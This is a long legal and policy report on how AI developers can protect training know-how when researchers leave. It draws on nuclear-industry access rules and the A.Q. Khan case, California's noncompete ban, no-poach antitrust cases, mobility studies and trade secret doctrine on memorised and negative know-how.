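Part 810 can therefore apply to an engineer who takes only experience to a job abroad. In 2017 a US court sentenced Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer, to two years in prison after he admitted recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company without the Department of Energy's permission. The rule can also apply inside the United States when a company shares technology with a foreign employee. But it does not stop an American engineer from joining an American competitor, so nuclear companies rely on contracts and trade secret law to protect their commercial secrets in that case, as companies in other industries do.

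### A. Q. Khan

The most consequential case of a nuclear worker leaving with secrets is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined a Dutch engineering laboratory called FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 FDO sent Khan to the enrichment plant at Almelo for 16 days to help translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge. After India tested a nuclear device that May, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services.

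FDO became suspicious and moved Khan away from enrichment work in October 1975. In December he travelled to Pakistan, apparently on holiday, and resigned from there. He had copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of parts suppliers. He had three years of experience in the field, and wrote to former colleagues asking for more technical details. From 1976 he led Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

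The rules for ending access would have done little to stop A.Q. Khan. He had already seen the German designs by the time FDO restricted his work, and he never came back for any kind of exit briefing. After losing access, he could still write to people who had it. Compartmentalisation in 1974 would have had a better chance of stopping him, because FDO, a contractor, sent him to translate some of the most sensitive documents in the programme even though he was a metallurgist.

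Legal action afterwards was no more effective. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempted espionage over the letters, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Suspicion hadn't stopped him either. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow his activities.

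Pakistan needed more than Khan's papers and know-how to build a bomb. It also needed years of work, a state budget, many other scientists and a great deal of equipment from foreign suppliers. Khan's list of suppliers was therefore valuable, even though it contained no scientific discovery, because it saved Pakistan from having to find out which companies could make the parts.

His case is also a poor guide to ordinary departures. He copied secret designs for a government that wanted nuclear weapons, while most people who leave an AI company want a better job or a company of their own. His case shows how much harm one departing employee can do in the worst circumstances, but not how often that happens.

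### What AI companies could copy

Outage contractors move at least as often as AI researchers, so mobility alone doesn't make the nuclear model irrelevant. But the model has no equivalent of the researcher who takes valuable, unclassified knowledge to a competitor in the same country. An AI company that copied all of the model's access rules would have better control of its files and accounts, but its researchers could still take what they know to a competitor.

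An AI company could adopt many of the access rules without help from the state. It could re-approve each month the list of people who can access its model weights, remove old permissions when someone changes teams, and hold an exit briefing with a signed statement. The nuclear scale for time away could also be useful when former staff return. Zoph and Lilian Weng each rejoined OpenAI after more than a year elsewhere. A nuclear operator would have reviewed that whole period before restoring their access, whereas a company pleased to have someone back may be tempted to treat them as already trusted.

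The nuclear industry's shared record of people who lost access for misconduct is harder for AI developers to copy. Nuclear operators have to share such information as a condition of running a reactor, and the NRC can inspect how they do it. US AI developers need no comparable licence. If they set up a register themselves, they would have to agree on what counts as misconduct and give researchers a way to challenge an entry. They might also face accusations of blacklisting or of illegally agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

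Only a government can impose a lifelong criminal duty of secrecy or require permission before someone shares a skill abroad. An export rule modelled on Part 810 could cover a researcher who joins a foreign developer, but not one who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. Rules modelled on Restricted Data could prevent both from passing on an algorithmic insight, but would have much greater drawbacks. They could bind people who had the same idea independently, and would take whole subjects out of open research. They would also be slow, and a rival could rediscover a short-lived insight before officials decided whether to make it secret.

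## California's ban on noncompetes

In most of the United States, an employer worried about what a departing researcher knows can rely on a noncompete clause in the employment contract. These clauses are almost always void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. A California employer can still enforce a confidentiality agreement with a former researcher, but it generally can't stop them from joining a competitor immediately.

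### Void, not weakly enforced

California adopted the ban in 1872. The current text, § 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, voids any contract to the extent that it leaves someone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". Most other states enforce a noncompete if its length and geographical area are reasonable, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a guide to California employment rules by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

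A reasonableness test can help the employer even when the clause is unreasonable. The worker can't be sure whether the clause is enforceable until a judge rules, and in many states the judge may narrow an excessive clause and enforce the rest. Often a lawyer's letter is enough to make the worker or the new employer back out. California judges don't weigh the employer's reasons. They also won't narrow a clause to make it enforceable, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Non Competes in California* (2025).

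The California Supreme Court settled how strict the rule is in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His contract let him join any competitor, but for 18 months after leaving he could not serve clients he had recently worked for, and for 12 months he could not solicit clients of his office. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, the bank HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from the restrictions only if he gave up any legal claims against it. He refused and lost both his job and the HSBC offer.

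Some federal courts had upheld clauses like his because they closed off only part of a person's profession. The California court rejected this "narrow restraint" exception, reasoning that the legislature could have limited the ban to unreasonable restraints but had not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) notes that the ruling also covered the promise not to solicit clients.

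A careful security team at an AI company would probably want a narrow clause, such as one that lets a researcher join any rival but bars them from training large models for six months. This clause would restrict the researcher far less than a full noncompete, but it would very probably still be void under *Edwards*.

A contract that bars employees from recruiting former colleagues is also risky for the employer. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare*, a 2018 case about recruiters of travelling nurses, a California appeal court voided a promise not to solicit co-workers. When a team leader leaves, the rest of the team may follow, as happened at Thinking Machines Lab, and the company therefore can't count on a contract to stop them.

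### What the ban leaves in place

Section 16600 doesn't protect employees who compete with their employer while they still work for it. A California appeals court confirmed this in 2020 in *Techno Lite v. Emcod*, which concerned employees who had built a rival business on the side. The same applies to a researcher who runs a competing start-up before resigning.

Ordinary nondisclosure agreements remain enforceable too, though an employer can draft one so broadly that it works as a noncompete. In *Brown v. TGS Management*, also from 2020, an appeal court struck down confidentiality terms that would in effect have barred a computerised-trading specialist from his field. A court could do the same to an AI company's terms if they define nearly everything a researcher learns about training models as confidential.

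Lawyers used to speak of a "trade secrets exception", under which an employer could enforce a noncompete if it needed one to protect its secrets. The *Edwards* court had expected to rule on the exception but declined to in a footnote, according to Mondaq (2008). Other courts had already become sceptical of it and treated it as little more than a reminder that a contract can protect real trade secrets, which the law protects anyway.

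The statutory exceptions mostly concern people who sell or leave a business they own. Under Business and Professions Code section 16601, someone who sells a business's goodwill, or all of their ownership interest in it, may promise the buyer not to compete. The promise can cover only the area where the business operated and can last only while the buyer carries on a similar business there. Section 16602 has a similar rule for departing partners, and section 16602.5 has one for members of a limited liability company.

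The exception for sales could allow a noncompete that binds the founder of an AI start-up, but not most of its staff. Freshfields point out that an employee with unexercised stock options has no shares to sell yet. Lawyers also avoid binding people with less than about 1% of the shares, since a court might regard the sale as a pretext. Most think the longest term a court would accept is three or four years from the deal's closing. A 2024 appeal ruling, *Samuelian v. Life Generations Healthcare*, allowed more room for noncompetes when owners sell only part of a business, but Freshfields advise caution about relying on it.

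Hire-and-license deals fit the sale-of-business exception badly. A founder who licenses technology to Google or Meta and takes a job there has not sold the business, so a noncompete in the new employment contract would be void. If the buyer also acquires all of the founder's shares, the parties have a better argument for enforcing a noncompete, but they would need to tie it to the sale and not to the job.

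Businesses have more freedom to limit competition in contracts with each other. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a later ruling applies a more lenient test outside employment, similar to the one in antitrust law, based on whether the restriction harms competition. Two AI companies working on a joint project could agree to some limits on competing products, but they couldn't use this test to enforce a noncompete against an employee.

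### The additions of 2024

A void noncompete can still keep people in their jobs if they don't know it is void. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed American workers in 2014 and found noncompetes nearly as common in states that do not enforce them as in states that do. In 2023, California passed two laws against the use of void noncompetes, and both took effect on 1 January 2024.

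The California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023), or Assembly Bill 1076, wrote the *Edwards* reading into section 16600 and added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify current staff, and anyone employed after 1 January 2022, that their clauses were void, writing to each person individually by post and email. A violation counts as unfair competition, for which public prosecutors can seek civil penalties.

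A companion law, Senate Bill 699, added section 16600.5, which makes a void noncompete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" and forbids employers from trying to enforce one even if the employee worked outside California. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for damages, a court order or both, and those who win also recover legal fees. The law firm Freshfields warns companies against including a doubtful clause in the belief that they risk nothing worse than losing in court.

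A researcher who signs a noncompete in New York and then moves to San Francisco can therefore ask a California court for protection. That protection is less certain when the old employer sues first in another state. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Boston betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had agreed to a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to California to work for a rival, Fanatics. A federal court in Massachusetts barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California, for a year, and an appeals court upheld the order that September. Section 16600.5 cannot require judges in other states to put California's policy ahead of their own state's.

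California's Labor Code generally stops employers from making people who work in the state bring their disputes elsewhere or accept another state's law. The protection doesn't cover someone whose own lawyer negotiated those terms. Senior people may therefore have less protection than junior ones, since a star researcher with a nine-figure pay package is likely to have had such a lawyer.

### Inevitable disclosure

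An employer without a noncompete might still ask a judge to block a move on the ground that the person couldn't do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this inevitable disclosure. The employer doesn't have to show that the person copied files or planned to reveal anything, so the argument would suit an AI company worried about what departing staff remember. A researcher who has seen an expensive approach fail can hardly recommend it to a new employer in good faith, even if they are trying to keep the failure secret.

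The argument's best-known success is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. William Redmond had managed part of PepsiCo's business and knew its plans for sports drinks and bottled teas. He accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which owned the competing brands Gatorade and Snapple. The court agreed that he would have to draw on PepsiCo's plans in making decisions at Quaker, and upheld an order keeping him from the job for about five months. It also doubted his honesty, because he had misled PepsiCo about the offer.

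In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeal court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine even though the facts strongly favored the employer. Douglas Whyte, a senior sales executive at the lock manufacturer Schlage, left for a direct competitor. He had signed only a confidentiality agreement, and he kept attending important meetings at Schlage after accepting the new job, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. His position was close to that of an AI executive who keeps full access while negotiating with a rival.

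Schlage still lost on this point. FindLaw reports that the court called the doctrine an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete". In the court's view, the employer would get a restriction it had never paid for, and the employee would have no chance to refuse or bargain. This objection is especially strong in California, where even a restriction the employee had agreed to would have been void.

Whyte's former employer could still have sought a court order if it had evidence that he was using its trade secrets or threatening to. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a similar distinction in the *Civil proceedings* section of the U.S. Code. A court may forbid actual or threatened misuse of a trade secret, but its order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely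 on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law that protects the right to practise a profession.

Suppose a researcher leaves one AI company for another, and the old employer finds messages in which the researcher offers to rebuild its training pipeline at the new company. A federal judge could order the researcher to return files, not to disclose particular techniques, and perhaps to stay off a particular project for a time. Without such evidence, a good memory and a similar job title would not be enough to justify such an order. But the Act does not displace state trade secret law, so an employer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure can still try that argument under state law.

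### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

Employers that can't bar their workers from joining a competitor might be tempted to agree not to recruit from each other. In the 2000s, executives at several of Silicon Valley's largest companies agreed, without their employees' knowledge, not to make unsolicited approaches to one another's staff. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

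The US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010, and Lucasfilm that December. It argued that the pacts broke the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, because employers compete for workers much as they compete for customers. All seven companies settled and promised to stop. About 64,000 technical workers then brought a class action. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with the four remaining defendants as too low, and in 2015 she approved one for $415 million, or about $6,500 a worker before legal fees.

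Antitrust law allows some hiring restrictions that support a genuine joint project. If two companies assign engineers to a shared product, they may be able to agree not to recruit from that team while the work lasts. The Silicon Valley pacts covered whole workforces and had no such limit. A company can also make its own decisions about hiring and pay. Dario Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers was lawful because Anthropic decided it alone. An agreement among several companies to do the same would have been a serious antitrust risk.

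Since 2016 the Justice Department has treated no-poach agreements with no wider purpose as possible crimes. Its record in court is mixed, and in 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in an early prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the department, includes no-poach and no-hire agreements in its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes in 2026*. California's statute gives workers another argument, because section 16600 also applies to contracts to which the restrained person is not a party.

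AI developers would take a legal risk by agreeing that anyone who knows how to train a frontier model must wait six months before moving between them, even if every signatory wanted to slow the spread of dangerous techniques. They would need an exemption from Congress, or at least some assurance from the antitrust authorities, and workers might still sue.

### The rest of the country in late 2026

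In 2024 the FTC issued a nationwide rule similar to California's, which would have banned nearly all new noncompetes while leaving existing ones in force for senior executives. Federal judges in two cases blocked the agency from enforcing it weeks before it was due to take effect. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3-1 to drop their appeals, as Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025) reports, and in February 2026 the FTC removed the rule from the federal code.

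State law therefore decides most cases again, although the agency still pursues individual employers whose noncompetes it considers unfair, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule*. Two bills are before Congress. A Democratic and a Republican representative reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act on 1 September 2026. It would limit noncompetes "except in certain cases", according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026). The Workers' Right to Compete Act followed in October. It would protect only employees earning under $100,000, according to McGreevy's *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul* (2026), so it would not cover most AI researchers.

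Many state reforms leave out highly paid technology workers. *Why physician noncompetes are under fire* (Mathewes, 2026) cites an analysis that found fourteen states have limited noncompetes for health workers since 2024. Colorado allows noncompetes for highly paid workers but penalizes employers who misuse them. On 5 November 2026, its appeal court ruled that those penalties apply to contracts signed before August 2022, according to Littler's *Colorado Extends Noncompete Penalties to Older Agreements*. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban most employee noncompetes. Florida instead strengthened them in 2025 and now lets employers bind some high earners for up to four years.

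An AI company with offices in several states may have staff doing the same work under opposite rules. It could ask a researcher in New York to sign a noncompete that would be unlawful in San Francisco. But if rivals are hiring in both places, the researcher may prefer to work in California.

### Evidence on noncompetes and mobility

Economists have tried to measure how much these laws change behaviour. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the region's reputation for frequent job changes. They used data for 1994 to 2001 from the monthly household survey behind the official US employment figures, and compared college-educated men in the computer industry across the main computer clusters. Living in Silicon Valley raised the chance of changing employers in a given month by 0.8 percentage points, to about 40% above the sample average.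 That is nearly ten extra moves a year per 100 workers.

Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that something statewide, and not just the valley's culture, affects mobility. The noncompete ban is an obvious possible explanation, but Californians outside the computer industry did not change jobs more often than people in other states, although the same law applied to them. The ban seems to allow mobility, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. Comparing places also can't rule out the effect of other differences, such as the number of nearby employers.

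Michigan provides better evidence of cause and effect because the law changed within one state. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but a 1985 antitrust reform repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared Michigan's inventors, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states.

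The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, which makes sense because they have fewer employers to choose from. Many AI researchers are in that position. But a move appears in patent records only if the inventor files patents at both jobs, and AI companies keep many of their best techniques secret instead of patenting them.

Hawaii made the opposite change when it banned noncompetes for technology workers in July 2015. *Locked In?*, a 2022 paper by Natarajan Balasubramanian and four colleagues, compared workers the ban covered with workers it did not. Mobility rose by about 11% and the pay of new hires by about 4%. Hawaii's technology sector is small and far from other employers, so these numbers may not apply to San Francisco. Still, the Michigan and Hawaii studies found changes in the expected directions after opposite reforms thirty years apart, which makes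 coincidence less likely.

Employers may still lose something when noncompetes are banned. Jessica Jeffers's 2024 article, *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, examined states where noncompetes became easier to enforce. Existing companies that relied on skilled staff invested more, and fewer new companies started. An AI developer could fairly argue that it would spend more on research if its researchers were less likely to take the results to a competitor. But *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years, with patents weighted by how often later ones cited them. This suggests that the extra investment doesn't make up for fewer ideas spreading between companies.

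### Spillovers, and what the studies do not measure

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson made the best-known case for the ban in a 1999 article, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*. He wanted to explain why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology district around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had credited the valley's open, informal business culture. Gilson thought that culture arose because California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce noncompetes.

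His argument starts from knowledge spillovers, the benefits that other companies get from what one company has learned. Engineers who change jobs carry know-how with them, and their new employers combine it with their own. When one product matures, people can regroup around the next, as engineers in the valley did when they moved from semiconductors to personal computers and then to the internet. Each employer would rather keep its own engineers and hire everyone else's. But if every employer could keep its engineers, the spillovers would stop and all of them would have less knowledge to use. The ban solves this problem by preventing every employer from holding engineers with noncompetes.

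Gilson did not think every region should copy California, because spillovers also reduce the reward for doing research, and in some industries that loss could outweigh the gain. He regarded the ban as a historical accident, since it dates from 1872, long before the semiconductor industry existed. The later studies support the first step of his argument, that the law affects how often people move. They give weaker support to the claim that the law made the region rich, because Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, military contracts and venture capital.

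For most technologies, the worst result of a spillover is that the first company earns less from its invention, but some AI techniques could do more damage. If a departing researcher helps a second company train, at much lower cost, a model that can assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, most of the people at risk are outside both companies. Their losses don't appear in data on job moves, wages, investment or patents, and a researcher counting new companies or citations would record the technique's spread as a gain. Faster spread may also shorten the leading developer's head start, leaving it less time to test a model before competitors catch up.

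This objection is serious, and the economic studies can't refute it, but they can't show that the danger is large either. Nobody has measured how much hazardous know-how spreads through job changes compared with published papers, openly released models or independent discovery. Job changes also spread safety methods and let people leave an employer they consider reckless without leaving the field. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over safety, and a one-year noncompete would have delayed their new company.

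Even if the danger is large, a noncompete is a poor way to reduce it. The employer chooses when to enforce the clause. A company has a commercial reason to enforce it against a product manager who knows nothing hazardous, and to waive it for a researcher who does if a rival offers enough money for a licence. The clause also does nothing to stop a current employee from passing a technique to a foreign government.

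## Where the law separates skill from secrets

A California employer can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but it can sue if the researcher uses its trade secrets there. To win, it has to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The law also leaves workers free to use their general skill, which in AI research can be hard to tell apart from knowledge of how one company does things.

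### The elements of a trade secret

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), sets the usual two conditions for a trade secret. The information must have actual or potential value from not being generally known, and there must be reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It can be a formula, program, method, technique or compilation, so a method for training a model could qualify as easily as source code.

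Information is "generally known" if it is known to the public or to the people who could profit from it. A technique that every large AI developer already uses is therefore not a secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. If two companies each discovered a technique privately, both could still treat it as a secret as long as most of their competitors lacked it. What counts as a reasonable effort to protect a secret depends on the circumstances. A company that lets all its engineers open its training recipes has a weaker case than one that limits access to the people who need them, so compartmentalisation has legal as well as practical value.

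The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is similar. Its definitions, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2021 Edition* (2021), cover technical and business information "whether tangible or intangible". But information is not a secret under the federal Act if competitors could readily work it out by proper means. California dropped that condition from its definition, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015) notes, and the state's jury instructions treat it as a defence. This shifts the burden of proof when, for example, a researcher takes a tuning trick that any competent team could find in an afternoon. Under federal law the old employer must prove that the trick was not easy to find, while under California law the researcher must prove that it was.

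### Acquisition, disclosure and use

A person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring it, disclosing it or using it. Acquisition is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Employees who learned a technique to do their jobs acquired it properly. If they leave with it only in memory, they misappropriate it only if they later disclose or use it without permission and know, or have reason to know, that they learned it under a duty of secrecy.

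A researcher who explains an old employer's recipe in a job interview has disclosed it even if nobody at the new company tries it, and a founder who builds a model with the recipe has used it even without telling anyone. The new employer is also liable if it uses the recipe knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who owed a duty of secrecy. A warning letter from the old employer can make it hard for the new one to claim ignorance.

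A California appeal court held in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Under this rule, a researcher who remembers a recipe but never applies or repeats it has done nothing unlawful. The distinction between possession and use was important in xAI's suit against OpenAI.

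### General knowledge, skill and experience

Courts in all fifty states agree that an employer can't claim an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. In *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy points out that this rule conflicts with the basic principle that employers may share secrets with their staff without losing protection. Under the rule, a secret loses protection once it becomes part of an employee's general skill. Judges developed the rule, and no legislature has written it into a trade secret statute, so no official wording settles what counts as general skill.

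Hrdy argues that many courts now apply the rule badly. They check only whether people outside the company generally know the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. If neither is true, they treat it as potentially secret. In her view, this misses information that is secret to one company but that a worker has absorbed as part of a profession. The rule originally let people improve their skills at work and take them to the next job, so trade secret law did not cover what they needed to continue in their profession.

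This criticism applies strongly to AI. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a researcher may be able to learn to manage one only at such a company, which may have published little about it. A court that asked only those two questions could treat most of the researcher's professional experience as the employer's property. But Hrdy's test is also hard to apply, because the narrower a person's speciality, the more company-specific knowledge they can say they need to keep working in it.

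Some courts weigh several factors instead. A 1994 article, *Distinguishing Between an Employee's General Knowledge and Trade Secrets*, counted seven and found the line especially hard to draw for sophisticated employees in highly technical jobs. Bombard and Santeusanio (2018) write in *Distinguishing Employees' "General Skill or Knowledge" From Protectable Trade Secrets* that Massachusetts judges consider, among other things, whether the employee helped develop the information. This factor can help a researcher who invented a technique, but the company normally still owns the technique under the employment contract.

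Recent rulings are mixed for departing employees. Graves (2025), a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, criticises two rulings for loose language that aggressive employers could cite against departing staff. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Injunctions Become Patent Noncompetes* (2026) describes two others that favour workers. In one, a California judge refused to apply trade secret law to stop a former technical employee from using public information and general expertise.

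A confidentiality agreement can cover more than trade secret law does. Hrdy and Seaman recommend in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that such agreements expressly exclude general knowledge, skill and experience. This would clarify the worker's position, although the parties could still disagree about what the exclusion covers.

### Memorised secrets

Departing employees can be liable for using trade secrets even if they take no files. The Supreme Court of Washington State held this in a case about three insurance salesmen who left Ed Nowogroski Insurance in August 1993 for a rival agency and solicited their old customers. The trial judge had found that the customer information was a trade secret and had awarded Nowogroski $73,306 from one salesman, Jerry Kiser. Another, Darwin Rieck, testified that he knew his fifty largest customers well enough to need no written list. The judge awarded nothing for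 those fifty and $5,969.50 for the rest.

In *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999), Chief Justice Guy wrote that it made no difference whether customer information was on paper or in someone's head. He declined to adopt an older "memory rule", which let former agents use customer names they remembered. Courts in some states, including Georgia and Louisiana, had protected only written lists, but Guy found that most modern courts agreed with him, including a California appeal court in *Morlife v. Perry* (1997).

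The ruling is less useful for deciding what an AI researcher may use from memory. Nobody in the appeal disputed that the customer information was secret, so the judges only had to decide whether memorizing it changed its status. A list of customers and policy expiry dates is also clearly defined, and a salesman can still sell insurance without it. A researcher's memory of a training method is mixed with judgement about when the method works, and that judgement may count as skill.

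In *Can't Get It out of My Head*, Timothy Murphy (2023) argues that courts should look more closely at the person's state of mind. Some people deliberately memorise a secret to use elsewhere, while others remember it without trying, forget where they learned it, or sincerely believe they thought of it themselves. The state and federal Acts require that the person knew or had reason to know of the duty of secrecy, but Murphy finds that courts apply this condition inconsistently and sometimes ignore it. He would find misappropriation by memory only where there was deliberate copying or other culpable conduct.

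His approach would protect the researcher who doesn't recognise a remembered idea as proprietary, but the words "reason to know" limit that protection. If an employer said in an exit briefing that a particular recipe was secret, the researcher would find it hard to claim ignorance a month later. A statement that everything at the company is confidential would give much less guidance.

### Failed experiments

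Knowledge of what doesn't work, which lawyers call negative know-how, can qualify as a trade secret because it spares a competitor the same mistakes. *Trade Secrets*, a guide by the law firm network ALFA International, states that long and expensive research showing that a process will not work can have independent economic value.

It is harder to decide what counts as using knowledge of a failure. A researcher can use a recipe by typing it into a configuration file, but can use knowledge of a failure by never suggesting the failed approach. A judge who forbade this would in effect be ordering the researcher to spend the new employer's money on approaches known to fail. Disclosure is easier to identify, because a researcher who gives new colleagues the results of the former employer's failed experiments, with the model sizes and settings, has passed on specific information that cost money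 to produce.

In *Spill Your Trade Secrets* (2017), the legal scholar Laura Pedraza-Fariña recommends that judges exclude technical negative know-how from protection in industries where progress is rapid, many companies hold parts of the relevant knowledge, and local engineers habitually share information, often around a university. Under those conditions, she argues, weak protection is more likely to encourage open exchange than to make companies hide more. The San Francisco Bay Area fits much of this description, but AI companies there have become more secretive about their research, so the habit of sharing may be weaker than her argument assumes. Her recommendation does not describe current law.

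### How precisely the owner must describe the secret

If an employer sues over "our training know-how", the researcher can't tell which memories are off limits. The employer could also demand the rival's internal documents and then claim whatever it found there as its own secret. California tries to prevent this by requiring an employer suing under the state Act to identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before it begins discovery, the stage when each side can obtain evidence from the other (section 2019.210, in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, 2025).

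The law firm Fish & Richardson traces the rule to an earlier California case, *Diodes v. Franzen*. The judges in that case wanted a description that separated the secret from general knowledge in the trade and showed the defendant at least its boundaries. Fish & Richardson's *Unlocking California's Trade Secret Identification Requirement* explains that the trial judge largely decides how much detail this takes. In *Perlan Therapeutics, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Ikola, 2009), the trial judge stopped a biotechnology company from seeking evidence because its description fell short.

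The federal Act has no such rule about timing. Quintara and Ruifeng, two California companies that analyse DNA sequences, worked together until 2019. Quintara alleged that Ruifeng then locked it out of its office, took its equipment and hired its employees. Quintara sued in 2020 under federal law alone. The trial judge, William Alsup, ordered Quintara to set out each secret in numbered elements, like the claims in a patent. He found the result inadequate and struck out nine of the eleven secrets. Quintara later dropped one of the remaining two, and a jury found for Ruifeng on the other.

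In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Alsup had gone too far. Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* that a federal plaintiff must eventually describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from what skilled people in the trade know. Whether it has done so is a question of fact, normally for trial or for summary judgment, when a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The plaintiff may refine its description as it obtains evidence. Johnstone noted that a plaintiff has good reason to be cautious at first, since a precise description shows a competitor where the real secrets are.

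The decision gives employers more leeway, within limits. Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) notes that judges can still manage disclosure, which can help defendants. A judge could, for instance, limit the first round of evidence to what the secret is. White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California* notes that the Ninth Circuit also left open whether section 2019.210 binds federal courts hearing claims under California's Act. An AI company that wants to avoid an early, detailed description now has a reason to sue under federal law only.

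### A researcher changes jobs

Suppose a researcher who worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, leaves one San Francisco AI company for another. The researcher took no files but remembers several published methods, has a feel for debugging large training runs, and knows an unpublished recipe for mixing data and that three approaches failed.

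The published methods are free for anyone to use. The old employer could still have a claim if the researcher also passed on unpublished settings, or a valuable combination of public methods that competitors did not know, because such a combination can itself be a trade secret. The case is less clear when the methods are published but nobody outside the company knows which of them it chose for its best model. If that choice took months of expensive testing, the company could plausibly call it a trade secret.

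The researcher's feel for debugging probably counts as skill. It includes knowing what a sudden jump in the model's error rate tends to mean, when to restart from a saved copy, and when to suspect a faulty chip. The answer could change if the researcher reproduced a confidential troubleshooting manual with specific thresholds and fixes. It could also change if the judge used the shortcut Hrdy criticises, because the old employer never published this knowledge and the researcher did not have it before joining.

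The data recipe is the best candidate for a trade secret. If it gives the share of web pages, computer code and mathematics in the training data at each stage, it is specific, the company could describe it in a sealed court filing, and competitors would pay to know it. In California, it makes no difference whether the researcher memorised the recipe or took it in a file. The old employer's case would weaken if a published paper had given similar proportions, if the company had let the recipe circulate without restrictions, or if the new employer had dated records showing that it found the same mix before the researcher arrived.

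How far the researcher must depart from the recipe is unsettled. They might start from different proportions and reach a similar mix after a few tests, partly because they already knew where to look. Or they might remember only that adding more code late in training helped. A general lesson like that is closer to skill than the exact proportions are, but no clear rule sets the level of detail at which it becomes a secret.

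The three failures are the hardest to classify. Suppose one involved a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The details of those experiments could be a trade secret if the experiments were costly and competitors did not know the result. If the researcher sent the new team a message advising against that optimiser and included results from memory, the message would be good evidence of disclosure. If the researcher never proposed the optimiser, the old employer would have little evidence, and a court might not consider that a use of the secret. A published paper reporting the same failure would probably defeat the claim, and evidence that most specialists would have expected the failure might also defeat it.

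### Proving use inside a trained model

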